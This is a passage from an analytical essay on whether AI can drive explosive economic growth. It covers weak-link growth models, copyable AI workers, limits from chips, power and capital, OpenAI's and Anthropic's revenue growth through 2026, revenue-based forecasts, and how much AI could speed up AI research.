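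Jones and Tonetti applied this formula to software, which is about 2% of the American economy. If productivity became unlimited in everything software now does, output would rise by about 2% with σ at 0.5, and by less than 1% at their preferred value of 0.3. They also calculated that if AI did half of all paid work, which accounts for a third of GDP, with unlimited productivity, output would rise by less than 20% with σ at 0.3.

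These calculations leave out two things that would make the gains larger. Workers whose tasks AI takes over can move to the tasks that remain, and the set of automated tasks can keep growing, as it has for centuries. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth between then and 2023 would not have happened, even if machines had still improved at their actual pace at the tasks already automated.

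### The case that weak links hold growth back

Economists call a task that limits everything else a weak link. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) uses this idea to explain how automation could continue for two hundred years without making growth accelerate. The paper builds on William Baumol's observation in the 1960s that when productivity rises quickly in one sector, its products get cheaper and its share of the economy tends to shrink, as happened to farming. Spending shifts to sectors where productivity rises slowly, such as care and teaching, and these sectors increasingly determine how fast the whole economy can grow.

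In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, so the share of tasks that machines do approaches 100%. The economy grows steadily throughout, and the machines' share of GDP rises at first but levels off at around a third. People do fewer and fewer tasks but still earn about two thirds of all income, because those tasks are essential and have become expensive compared with the automated ones.

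Aghion and colleagues also worked out when growth would explode. If the elasticity of substitution is below 1, machines have to be able to do every task in producing goods or every task in producing ideas. If it is exactly 1, machines only need to be able to do a large enough fraction of the tasks. So a forecast of explosive growth from partial automation depends on tasks being easier to substitute for one another than they are in the weak-link argument.

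Jones and Tonetti quantify the argument with a model in which automation raises output, some of the output pays for research, and research makes more automation possible. They ran it with two assumptions about how fast machines improve.

| | Machines improve as in American business since 1950 | Machines improve everywhere as they did in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly productivity growth, compared with people's | 3.6 points faster | 9.5 points faster |
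| Growth in income per person at the start (2020) | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | nearly 10% in 2040 |
| Outcome | income in 2060 is 13% above its old trend | income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

Growth accelerates in both columns, so even the weak-link model does not imply that each tenfold increase takes longer than the last for the economy as a whole. When growth rises from 2% to 2.5%, a tenfold increase takes over 20 years less. In the second column, income per person grows tenfold in less than 30 years. Weak links delay the acceleration here, and they make growth harder with size only for a sector whose set of tasks has stopped growing.

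Whether some tasks will always need people hardly affects the first column for the next 75 years, but it determines what happens afterwards. If machines can never do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work. Like the ceiling of an S-curve, this limit is hard to detect until the economy gets close to it.

The model's inputs are less reliable than its equations. To measure how many tasks machines had taken over in each decade, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines started doing them. If automation actually happened at half the pace ChatGPT estimated, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The American economy is also already growing much more slowly than the second column projects.

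Jones and Tonetti base their elasticity of 0.3 on studies of how easily firms replace workers with equipment. These studies mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7, but Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower than these estimates, because firms can also respond to high wages by automating more. The falling share of income going to computers independently supports a value below 1, though it doesn't show how far below.

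Some critics accept the logic but expect weak links to limit growth for less time. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, mainly because it assumes earlier automation than Jones and Tonetti do. Coey (2025) objects instead that AI could transform large parts of the economy and greatly raise living standards even if total GDP grows slowly. If so, someone who cares about medicine or energy should focus mostly on how much AI will improve those sectors, rather than on GDP growth.

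Trammell doubts that work divides neatly into tasks. In his example, a researcher has to explain something to him by email and then discuss it on a video call. An AI could write the email, but she would then have to study its wording before the call, so it is quicker to write it herself. By a count of tasks, AI could do half her work, but using it would save her no time. If much work is like this, gains from automation will come later than the models imply and then more suddenly, when AI can do the whole job.

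### Workers that can be copied

Ege Erdil said in 2023 that the step from $100 billion to $10 trillion was the harder one. In the same year, he co-wrote one of the most detailed arguments for very fast growth, *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). Erdil and Besiroglu thought AI was about as likely as not to push world growth above 30% a year if it becomes able to do most or all human work this century. The two views are compatible because an industry that sells tools to human workers can run into limits that would not apply to one that supplies the workers.

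Their main argument is that AI would let investors add workers as well as factories. A company that doubles its factories and its workforce should roughly double its output, and if it also does more research, each factory will produce more than before. Doubling everything, including research, therefore more than doubles output, which economists call increasing returns to scale. Investors can't buy more people, but, as Besiroglu also argued in his debate with Clancy, they could add AI workers by spending revenue on more chips, and those workers would earn more revenue to reinvest.

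Growth can accelerate this way even if doubling all physical inputs doesn't double output, but it must raise output by at least 60%. This means output has to rise at least in proportion to inputs raised to the power 0.68. Erdil and Besiroglu derived that threshold from estimates of how much harder new ideas have become to find in the United States. Estimates of the exponent for present-day economies are well above 0.68, but nobody knows whether they would hold in an economy many times larger.

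Erdil and Besiroglu also calculated what happens if technology stands still. If an AI worker needs as much computing as their central estimate for a human brain, its hardware and power cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. At that cost, an economy that invested 20% of its output could grow by more than 30% a year just by adding AI workers. If each worker needs ten times as much computing, explosive growth looks unlikely at those prices. The calculation assumes that the price of chips stays fixed however many chips people buy, as they acknowledge. This is a serious omission, because they estimated that all the computing hardware in the world at the time could run at most 100 million such workers.

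Their reply to the weak-link argument is that people can move to the tasks AI can't do. Suppose AI does 90% of tasks almost for free and σ is 0.5. By the formula above, output rises tenfold. But if all the people and equipment from those tasks move to the remaining 10%, each remaining task has ten times as much of both, and output rises a hundredfold. This reply is strong if people have enough time to retrain, but weaker if the change takes only two or three years, because a programmer can't become an electrician or a surgeon in that time.

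Epoch AI has since described another source of increasing returns. A company has to train an AI model only once, after which it can run as many copies as its chips allow. In its essay *Train once, deploy many*, Epoch AI writes output as proportional to

*I* × *T*^*c*

where *I* is the computing used to run the model, *T* is the computing used to train it, and *c* measures how much better training improves each copy. Epoch AI puts *c* at around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. A company that doubles its chips can then run twice as many copies of a model that is twice as productive, so its output quadruples.

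If AI systems could also manufacture chips and put all their output into making more, each doubling of the stock of chips would take less time than the last. Epoch AI doesn't expect this acceleration to continue indefinitely. The tradeoff between the computing used to train a model and the computing used to run it seems to hold over only a few orders of magnitude, and each product needs some minimum amount of computing no matter how good the model is.

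The essay sets price effects aside, but they make a large difference to revenue. If doubling the company's chips quadruples its output and *e* is 1.1, the price has to fall by 72% for customers to buy it all, and revenue rises by only 13%. Revenue keeps pace with the number of chips only if *e* is at least 2. Increasing returns in output can therefore come with sharply diminishing returns in revenue, unless customers keep finding new uses. The imagined economy of AIs building chips avoids the problem because it uses its output instead of selling it.

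Learning curves have a similar limitation. In many industries, unit costs fall by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. For solar panels it has been about 20%, so every tenfold increase in cumulative production cuts costs roughly in half. The percentage saving is the same at each tenfold step, so later steps are no harder in this respect. But halving the price brings in ten times as many sales only if *e* is above 3, and few products have demand that elastic for long. Solar power managed it with help from subsidies and a huge existing market for electricity.

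If prices stayed the same, reinvestment would also make every tenfold step equally hard. Suppose an industry needs $2 of equipment for each dollar of yearly revenue and spends 40% of its revenue on more equipment. Ignoring wear and tear, it then grows at a continuous rate of 20% a year, and each tenfold step takes 11.5 years, whether it starts from $1 billion or $1 trillion. A small industry can grow faster by borrowing or selling shares, but a large one has less scope to do so because there may not be enough outside money. If equipment becomes more expensive or the product becomes cheaper, the industry needs more than $2 of equipment per dollar of revenue, and growth slows.

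The two sides rely on different premises. Weak links keep growth modest only if some essential work stays with people for decades and little else can substitute for it. Explosive growth requires AI to take over nearly all work, including physical work, fairly quickly and at a cost that stays low even when demand for chips surges. Neither side has much direct evidence, since no economy has automated most of its work within a few years. The history of partial automation favours the first premise, but it is a poor guide to what would happen if the last tasks were automated too.

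### Chips, electricity and capital

Erdil and Besiroglu found that physical limits on output are far off. Sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and only about 1.5% of habitable land is built up. That leaves room for output to grow about a hundredfold even with no gains in efficiency. Still, their crude estimate from past growth gives a 40% chance that some new bottleneck appears before growth speeds up tenfold, although they thought the true chance was lower.

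The amount of sunlight, however, is a poor guide to how fast anyone can build power stations. AI currently depends on a few products whose production takes years to expand. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a paper on AI pricing, states that the cost of running a model falls as operators use their chips more fully, up to a hard limit set by how many chips exist.

 Nearly all the most advanced ones come from a single manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, and a new chip factory takes several years to build.

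Input prices have begun to rise, as one would expect when an industry becomes a major customer. Ordinary computer memory more than doubled in price over the winter of 2025–26, after manufacturers switched production to the faster memory that AI chips need. Electricity costs have also risen in places with many data centres. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 American states, pays power stations to be available when demand peaks. That payment rose from $29 per megawatt per day for 2024–25 to $329 for 2026–27, and would have risen further without a price cap. PJM's independent monitor attributed much of the increase to data centres. These payments are only part of an electricity bill, but ten years ago data centres were too small a share of demand to have such an effect.

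The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres used about 415 TWh of electricity in 2024, roughly 1.5% of the world total. Ten times as much would be about 13% of the electricity the world used in 2025, close to total US consumption, and a hundred times as much would be more than the whole world used.

Capital spending has about the same room to grow. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent a little over $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, about 1.3% of American GDP, and planned to increase that by well over half in 2026. Some of that money goes abroad or into warehouses and ordinary computing, so it is only a rough measure of investment in AI. The world invests about $30 trillion a year. Ten times the four companies' 2025 spending would be more than an eighth of that, which is conceivable if investors expect high enough returns, but a hundred times would exceed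 the total.

Computing power can grow faster than the money and electricity that go into it, because chips keep improving. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the price of computing halves about every 2.5 years. At that rate, a fixed budget buys ten times as much computing after a little over eight years. AI companies have been expanding their computing much faster by spending more each year. If their budgets stopped growing, a tenfold increase would take roughly eight years.

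## AI revenue since 2023, and forecasts that extend it

AI companies can keep increasing their budgets only while revenue, or investors' hope of it, keeps up, as it has so far. The industry's annual revenue grew from $1 billion to $100 billion in about three years, which is the smaller of Erdil's two steps.

OpenAI and Anthropic account for most sales of the best AI models. Their combined run rate (recent revenue, usually one month's, scaled up to a full year) passed $1 billion in the second half of 2023 and $100 billion in the summer of 2026. By interpolation, it took roughly 20 months to grow from $1 billion to $10 billion and roughly 16 months to grow from $10 billion to $100 billion.

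| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Combined | Yearly growth since the previous row | Tenfold time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | about $2 billion | about $0.1 billion | $2.1 billion | | |
| Start of 2025 | $5.5 billion | $1 billion | $6.5 billion | 3.1-fold | 24 months |
| Start of 2026 | $21 billion | $9 billion (company) | $30 billion | 4.7-fold | 18 months |
| August 2026 | $40 billion (press) | $65 billion (press) | $105 billion | 7.5-fold | 14 months |
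| End of October 2026 | $50 billion (press) | $81 billion (company) | $131 billion | 2.4- to 2.9-fold | 26 to 31 months |

The combined figures up to August come from *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI. Anthropic gave the $81 billion figure in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026). OpenAI's figure was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

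Mills (2026) had reported a much higher figure in *Scoop* on 29 September, saying that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, but OpenAI's quarterly revenue fits the lower figure better. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) puts third-quarter revenue at $10 billion, an average annualized rate of $40 billion. If revenue grew steadily by 50% over the quarter, the annualized rate would have been about $49 billion by the end.

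### Anthropic's three tenfold years

Nobody outside the companies has verified these run rates, and a good month can inflate them. Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding twelve times its monthly subscription revenue. Revenue reported under standard accounting rules is more reliable, and Anthropic's is now available back to 2023. The table combines figures from Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) and *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026).

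| Year | Anthropic's revenue | Multiple of the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | |
| 2024 | about $390 million | 9.4 |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | 11.9 |
| 2026 | about $50 billion, if the fourth quarter only matches the third | 10.9 |

Anthropic's revenue took about the same time to grow tenfold at each step over three orders of magnitude, so by that measure each step was about equally hard. Clearer examples of uniform difficulty are hard to find, but Anthropic is an extreme case that people examine because it succeeded. OpenAI's growth was less even. According to You and Bye, its revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023 and then only threefold in 2024.

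The combined figures for OpenAI and Anthropic seem to show growth speeding up from 3.1-fold a year to 7.5-fold. You and Bye sensibly added the two companies together so that customers who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic would not look like growth. But when companies grow at different rates, their combined growth rate rises even if each company's own rate stays constant. Suppose one company starts at $2 billion and triples every year, while another starts at $0.1 billion and grows tenfold every year. Their combined revenue grows 3.3-fold in the first year, 4-fold in the second and 5.5-fold in the third.

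This invented pair of companies would have reached $7 billion, $28 billion and $154 billion after one, two and three years. The real pair reached $6.5 billion after one year, $30 billion after two, and $131 billion ten months into the third. So steady growth at each company, with the faster-growing one making up a growing share of the total, explains most of the acceleration.

### What the companies count as revenue

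Customers can buy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models directly or through a cloud provider such as Microsoft or Amazon. When a customer spends a dollar through a cloud provider, OpenAI counts only its share, about 20 cents, as revenue, while Anthropic counts the whole dollar, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. The share varies by partnership, so nobody can convert one company's figures exactly into the other's.

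The choice of method matters a good deal when comparing the two companies' size, but it has little effect on the trend. If a third of Anthropic's sales went through cloud providers, for example, OpenAI's method would reduce Anthropic's $81 billion to about $59 billion. The combined total would fall from $131 billion to $109 billion, a difference of about five weeks of growth at the average pace of 2026. Growth rates would change only if the share of sales through cloud providers had changed.

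Some AI revenue comes from other AI companies. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, probably including AI labs that train their own models on Claude's answers. These sales could disappear quickly if Anthropic blocked the accounts or the labs lost interest, but losing 7% of revenue would reduce the total by only about 0.03 orders of magnitude.

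Amazon and Alphabet own large stakes in Anthropic and also sell it computing power, so part of what they invest returns to them as cloud sales. Ehsan notes that this makes it hard to tell how much demand for their cloud services would exist without the investment. The arrangement inflates Amazon's and Alphabet's cloud revenue more than Anthropic's revenue.

Double counting is a bigger problem for estimates of the whole industry, because they include firms that resell the same models. The research group Exponential View tries to remove it, and estimates that all generative AI revenue was running at about $175 billion a year in June 2026 (cited in You and Bye). That is about 0.15% of gross world product, and the industry's value added would be a smaller share.

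### Did growth slow in the autumn of 2026?

In August, You and Bye already suspected that growth was slowing. The two companies had nearly doubled their combined run rate in the first three months of the year, to about $55 billion, and then took around four months to double it again. You and Bye warned against taking this calculation literally, because the dates and amounts were too rough.

Figures for Anthropic show that its revenue grew unevenly. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's run-rate revenue skyrockets past USD 30 billion mark* (2026) quotes the company's run rates for the end of 2025 and for April, and Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* includes the company's figure for February. Ehsan calculated the September figure.

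| Period in 2026 | Run rate at start and end | Average increase per month |
|---|---|---|
| January to mid-February | $9 billion to $14 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Mid-February to early April | $14 billion to $30 billion | $9 billion |
| Early April to July | $30 billion to $65 billion | $9 billion |
| August and September | $65 billion to $71 billion | $3 billion |
| October | $71 billion to $81 billion | $10 billion |

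Anthropic's monthly revenue increase shrank in August and September, as it would past the halfway point of an S-curve, but a strong month followed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had guessed in late October that growth would pick up again in the fourth quarter. So far it has, although one strong month is weak evidence either way.

Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter from the previous quarter, after growing by more than 140% in the second. Growth of 47% a quarter is still 4.6-fold a year, almost exactly the pace of the two companies together in 2025, which was widely considered extraordinary at the time.

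OpenAI's revenue is the stronger reason to suspect a slowdown. Its run rate did not grow in October or November, and one of the Wall Street Journal's sources said the November figure was nearly 20% below the company's outlook for the quarter. Two months is a short time, but at 3-fold growth a year the run rate would have risen by a fifth, so a standstill is a real departure from the trend.

In the prospectus, Anthropic also warned that growth in its run rate would slow, possibly sharply. The warning is weak evidence by itself, because companies that sell shares to the public list every risk they can think of. Anthropic's revenue target is more informative, because the company has reasons to make it ambitious. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026) gives the 2028 target as $190 billion to $200 billion. To reach it from about $50 billion in 2026, revenue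 would have to slightly less than double each year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about three and a half years instead of one.

### Less computing for each dollar

Anthropic's latest tenfold increase in revenue looks easier than the one before when difficulty is measured by inputs instead of time. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about 13 times what it had been in the same months of 2025, while its spending on computing and infrastructure was 4.3 times as high. Each dollar of revenue therefore took about a third as much of this spending as a year before.

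*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) estimated that the AI industry earned about $10,000 a year for every H100, the Nvidia chip that people in the field use as a unit of computing. Erdil thought this figure had stayed roughly constant since the release of ChatGPT, even though models had become much better, and that all revenue growth so far had come from adding chips. He saw no reason to expect the figure to rise dramatically before AI automated the whole economy, and would not have been surprised if it fell.

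Anthropic's accounts are an imperfect test of this. They cover only one company and measure spending rather than chips, and a large part of the spending goes on training and research. A company that has trained a good model can sell much more of it without training another, so spending per dollar of revenue naturally falls in a boom. Large expenses may also be still to come. Anthropic has committed to about $900 billion of future purchases and leases, mostly for computing, with about half due by the end of 2030. If revenue fell short, spending per dollar of revenue would rise again.

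### Better models or more customers

AI revenue can grow because better models do work that nobody would have paid earlier models to do, or because more people and firms find uses for existing models. In You and Bye's terms, the first source of growth is progress and the second is diffusion, and they think future AI revenue depends partly on the mix. If each improvement in the models sets off its own wave of adoption, revenue can keep rising as long as the models improve. If AI adoption overall is nearing saturation, better models will add less and less revenue.

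The timing of revenue growth suggests that AI progress was a cause. OpenAI's GPT-3, an earlier model that could write passable text, brought in tens of millions of dollars a year at most. ChatGPT and GPT-4 took the company past $1 billion. Growth then slowed until late 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. You and Bye suggest that at about that point, coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, became good enough to be worth a lot of money. Anthropic's revenue run rate more than tripled in the following quarter.

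OpenAI's sales followed the same pattern in the autumn. They surged after it launched GPT-6 in September, then stalled after GPT-6.2, which users received less warmly. The Wall Street Journal's sources blamed the stall largely on the newer model. But a company's sales depend on how its model compares with its rivals'. Customers who were unimpressed with GPT-6.2 could buy from Anthropic, whose run rate rose by $10 billion in October. So the episode is better evidence that customers choose the best model than that the industry needs better models to grow.

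The growth in customer numbers seems at first to favour diffusion. In the year to September 2026, the number of customers paying Anthropic $100,000 or more rose from over 950 to over 11,900, about 12.5-fold, while quarterly revenue rose 12.3-fold. Revenue per large customer therefore hardly changed, and nearly all the growth came as more customers reached that level of spending.

A firm that raises its spending from $50,000 to $500,000 counts as a new large customer, but it may have spent more because the new model could do more. A first-time customer may also have waited for a model that was good enough. Customer counts therefore can't separate growth caused by better models from growth with other causes. That would require sales data from a period when the models stayed the same, and no leading company has kept its models unchanged for long enough since 2023.

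For the same reason, the revenue record does not settle Kokotajlo's bet on frozen models. A hundredfold increase from the end of 2023 would bring OpenAI and Anthropic to about $210 billion a year, and by October 2026 they had reached $131 billion, with four years to go. He would be winning easily on these figures alone, but nobody knows how much of this money a frozen GPT-4 could have earned.

Revenue from old models isn't enough to answer the question either. GPT-4 earns little now because customers can get a better model for less. Under the bet's conditions, there would be no better model, and firms would have spent three years building products around the ones they had.

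You and Bye think revenue would almost certainly have kept growing for a while if AI progress had stopped in August 2026. If benchmark scores and revenue both grow quickly for another year, and the two companies' revenue passes $300 billion, they think AI will eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even if progress stops in August 2027.

They don't explain how they arrived at a trillion. If their estimate is right, diffusion alone would multiply revenue by a little over three, or about half an order of magnitude. The true multiple would be lower, because the trillion covers the whole industry and the $300 billion only two companies. Kokotajlo needed two orders of magnitude of revenue growth from the 2023 models. Those models were less useful but had spread much less, which left more room for diffusion. Even so, his figure looks high by comparison.

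### The companies Erdil imagined

In Erdil's 2023 scenario, individual AI companies reach about $30 billion a year in revenue after ten years. OpenAI was selling at a rate of about $2 billion a year at the time, so it would have had to grow by 31% a year, or tenfold every eight and a half years.

Anthropic's run rate passed $30 billion in April 2026, less than two and a half years later. Its actual revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33 billion. OpenAI passed $30 billion a year between April and August. Both companies thus took about a quarter of the ten years that Erdil had allowed for this growth.

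He expected growth towards $100 billion to be slow, but it was fast. This was a large error, though it concerns the easier half of his comparison. Growth from $100 billion to $10 trillion has barely begun, so we can't yet tell whether it is harder. The error should lower our confidence in his sense of when growth slows down, since he evidently expected a slowdown well before any company reached $30 billion.

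### Extending Nvidia's revenue

Two years later, Erdil tried to forecast when AI would be able to do all the work that people can do remotely. He chose to extend the trend in Nvidia's revenue because Nvidia publishes accounts every quarter and sells chips to nearly everyone in the industry. He also needed to know what revenue would correspond to automating all of that work.

Erdil's estimate starts with wages, which make up about 60% of American GDP. Jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of those wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so multiplying by four gives roughly $30 trillion. Erdil lowered the figure to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer jobs of this kind.

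If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at a constant percentage rate, it would reach $20 trillion in seven to eight years. Since early 2023, however, its growth had been closer to linear, with annualized revenue rising by about $20 billion each quarter. If revenue kept rising by $80 billion a year, it would take about 250 years to reach $20 trillion. Erdil thought a path between these two was most plausible, with the growth rate falling by about 30% each time revenue doubled, compared with 50% under linear growth.

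In the earlier formula for slowing growth, a 30% fall per doubling means *b* is about 0.5. The next table applies several values of *b* to an industry with $150 billion in revenue, roughly Nvidia's size at the time, that is initially growing fast enough to double in a year.

| Fall in the growth rate per doubling | *b* | Length of each tenfold step compared with the last | Time from $150 billion to $20 trillion |
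|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | the same | 7 years |
| 19% | 0.3 | 2 times as long | 16 years |
| 30% (Erdil's choice) | 0.5 | 3.3 times as long | 32 years |
| 50% (linear growth) | 1 | 10 times as long | 191 years |

All four rows start from the same revenue and growth rate. The forecasts range from 7 years to nearly two centuries only because the assumptions about later steps differ. The second row uses the slowdown in Mauboussin's data on large companies, which is mild but still more than doubles the wait. So Erdil was right that almost any allowance for slowing growth leads to a forecast of decades, or close to it.

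His own median forecast for automating remote work was about 20 years, based partly on a separate estimate of when the world's AI chips could match the computing power of all human brains.

The best evidence for Erdil's choice is the internet boom. By his figures, the worldwide revenue of internet companies doubled every year on average in the 1990s, from under $1 billion in 1990 to $800 billion in 2000. He counts at most two further doublings after inflation in the 25 years since, and the industry has still not reached $10 trillion. He made a similar comparison in 2023.

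The $800 billion must include a lot of network equipment and goods that people happened to buy online, since Amazon's sales in 2000 were below $3 billion. A broad definition makes the early growth look bigger and the later slowdown sharper. The boom also ended in a crash after investors paid for far more capacity than customers wanted, so part of the slowdown came from overbuilding rather than the industry's size.

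Revenue could also reach the $20 trillion threshold before or after AI automates all remote work. Nvidia sells an input, and if AI companies earned $20 trillion from remote work, they would presumably spend only part of it on chips. And competition might push the price of AI work far below the wages it replaces, so AI could do all remote work while the industry earned much less than $20 trillion.

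Erdil wrote that he would be surprised if AI industry revenue at least doubled every year for eight years. It more than doubled in the first year. He estimated it at the low tens of billions of dollars a year in April 2025, and Exponential View estimates $175 billion for June 2026. This is only one of the eight years, but growth did not slow as his middle forecast would have suggested.

### Extending the revenue of AI companies

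Forecasts that start from AI companies' sales reach large numbers sooner. You and Bye note that if AI companies' revenue tripled every year, it would reach the size of the world economy in about six years. They call this calculation very naive and do not believe it. They conclude only that within six years either this growth will slow or AI will have reshaped the whole economy, which is hard to dispute.

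The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, includes a similar calculation. In December 2025 the group put the revenue of frontier AI companies at something like $20 billion, growing 4.1-fold a year, which would bring it to $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The group admitted there was something silly about this, because every earlier fast-growing technology industry levelled off. It still gave the calculation some weight, reasoning that AI could in principle do everything and so might not level off.

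Growth at 4.1-fold a year would have brought revenue to about $65 billion ten months later, but OpenAI and Anthropic together were already at $131 billion. That is twice the forecast, yet at the same growth rate it brings the $100 trillion date forward by only about six months. A slowdown in growth matters much more. Starting from $131 billion and 4.1-fold annual growth, revenue reaches $100 trillion in under five years if *b* is 0 and in about 15 years if *b* is 0.3.

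In the summer of 2026, the AI Futures Project released a newer model that forecasts the leading AI company's revenue from AI capability instead of from the date. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI computes for each AI model from many benchmarks. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the index was rising by about 15 points a year. The forecast assumes that each additional point will keep multiplying revenue by the same factor.

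Forecasting revenue from an index of model ability has an advantage over extending a line through time, because if a chip shortage slows the improvement of models, the revenue forecast slows too. But this method assumes that every tenfold increase in revenue needs the same gain in ability. Another 15 points on the index might open a market ten times as large, or might mostly improve performance on work that customers already buy. The index can't be used to determine which, because it wasn't designed to measure economic value.

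The tenfold annual growth rate is also specific to Anthropic. The leading company's revenue grew more slowly, from about $2 billion at the start of 2024, when OpenAI led, to $81 billion in October 2026, when Anthropic did. That is a 40-fold increase in two years and ten months, or tenfold every 21 months. With the index rising 15 points a year, a tenfold increase in the leader's revenue would correspond to a rise of about 26 points in the index.

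The group expected growth to slow soon, and its median for the current rate was 5- to 7-fold a year, a range chosen by judgement, instead of the tenfold trend. They also listed influences on revenue that the model leaves out, such as the share of computing that companies use to serve customers and the profit they make on it. They give more weight to another method, which extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

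| Forecast or plan | Time assumed for the next tenfold step | Later steps | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, constant growth (Erdil) | about 3.5 years | the same | Nvidia's growth up to early 2025 |
| Nvidia, slowing growth (Erdil) | about 6 years | 3.3 times as long each | the internet boom, and Nvidia's nearly linear growth since 2023 |
| Revenue triples yearly (You and Bye) | 25 months | the same | OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024 |
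| 4.1-fold growth (AI Futures Project) | 20 months | the same | Epoch AI's revenue data up to 2025 |
| The same group's 2026 model | 14 to 17 months | depends on how fast models improve | revenue against benchmark scores, lowered by judgement |
| Anthropic's target for 2028 | about 3.5 years | not stated | the company's plans |

The revenue record provides no evidence for the entries in the third column. Its three years of data cover only the steps up to about $100 billion, so forecasters have to base their views of later steps on something else. Erdil uses earlier industries, while the AI Futures Project relies on the idea that AI, unlike those industries, may eventually be able to do any kind of work.

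Revenue over the next few years should distinguish between some of these forecasts. To reach the $300 billion that You and Bye named for August 2027, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue would have to grow about 2.9-fold a year from its level at the end of October 2026. That rate is at the top of the range for their growth since August. If they grew 5- to 7-fold a year, as the AI Futures Project assumed, their revenue would be between $470 billion and $610 billion by August 2027. At the pace of Anthropic's target, it would be about $220 billion.

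## Doubling the speed of research, compared with growth in dollars

Erdil thought that doubling the speed of AI research was at least as big a change as growing annual revenue from $100 billion to $10 trillion. The leading AI companies have now reached the bottom of that range. It is harder to tell how close they are to doubling their research speed, because nobody publishes figures for it as they do for quarterly revenue, and the answer depends a lot on which speed one measures.

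### Faster coding and faster research

Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at an AI company. Labour uplift covers everything the research staff do, including choosing experiments, interpreting results and sitting in meetings. Research speed-up is the factor by which AI increases how quickly the company finds ways to build better models.

These figures can differ widely within one company. Suppose research staff spend 40% of their time on code, and AI makes that part four times faster. By the bottleneck formula for speeding up only some tasks, their work as a whole goes 1.4 times as fast. They also need computing power for experiments, which faster coding doesn't provide, so research might speed up by only 15%. The company could honestly report a speedup of 4, 1.4 or 1.15 times.

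"Four times the labour" is also ambiguous. It can mean four times as many people or the same people working four times as fast. The larger team usually gets less done than the faster one, because its members have to coordinate and wait for one another. In one model, the AI Futures Project treats quadrupling headcount as equivalent to doubling speed.

The bottleneck formula also gives the share of research work, measured by the time it takes, that AI must speed up to make research faster by a given amount.

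| Research speed-up | Share of work, if AI makes it instant | Share of work, if AI makes it ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | 37% |
| 2 | 50% | 56% |
| 5 | 80% | 89% |
| 10 | 90% | 100% |

Doubling the speed of research requires half the work to take no time. In *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo guessed that his team at OpenAI could go something like ten times faster with AI engineers, which would require nine tenths of the work to take no time. Staff could speed up research somewhat more than the table shows by moving to the remaining tasks, but they can't shorten an experiment that needs two weeks on all the available chips.

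*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two ways AI can get better at research, assuming that research tasks are hard to substitute for one another. Greater efficiency gives a company more AI work from each chip, but it doesn't change the limit set by the tasks that only people can do. Greater capability raises that limit by reducing the share of those tasks. If their share falls from half to a tenth, the limit in the table rises from 2 to 10. The model leaves out the computing that experiments need, which may be the tighter constraint.

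### Researchers and chips

A simple rule shows what a shortage of chips would do:

progress = labour^0.4 × compute^0.6

Doubling both labour and compute doubles the pace of progress. If compute stays fixed, quadrupling labour raises the pace only 1.7 times, and doubling the pace takes 5.7 times the labour.

The exponents in this rule are only illustrative. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, explain how spending can suggest better ones. If a company divides its budget sensibly, an extra dollar brings the same benefit whether it is spent on staff or chips, and each input's exponent equals its share of spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training leading models. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.7 for labour, based on the labour share of American R&D spending,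 but that spending covers many fields that rely much less on expensive equipment than AI research does.

| Exponent on labour | Progress with four times the labour | Labour needed for 2x progress | Labour needed for 10x progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.6x | 8x | 1,000x |
| 0.4 | 1.7x | 5.7x | 316x |
| 0.7 | 2.6x | 2.7x | 27x |

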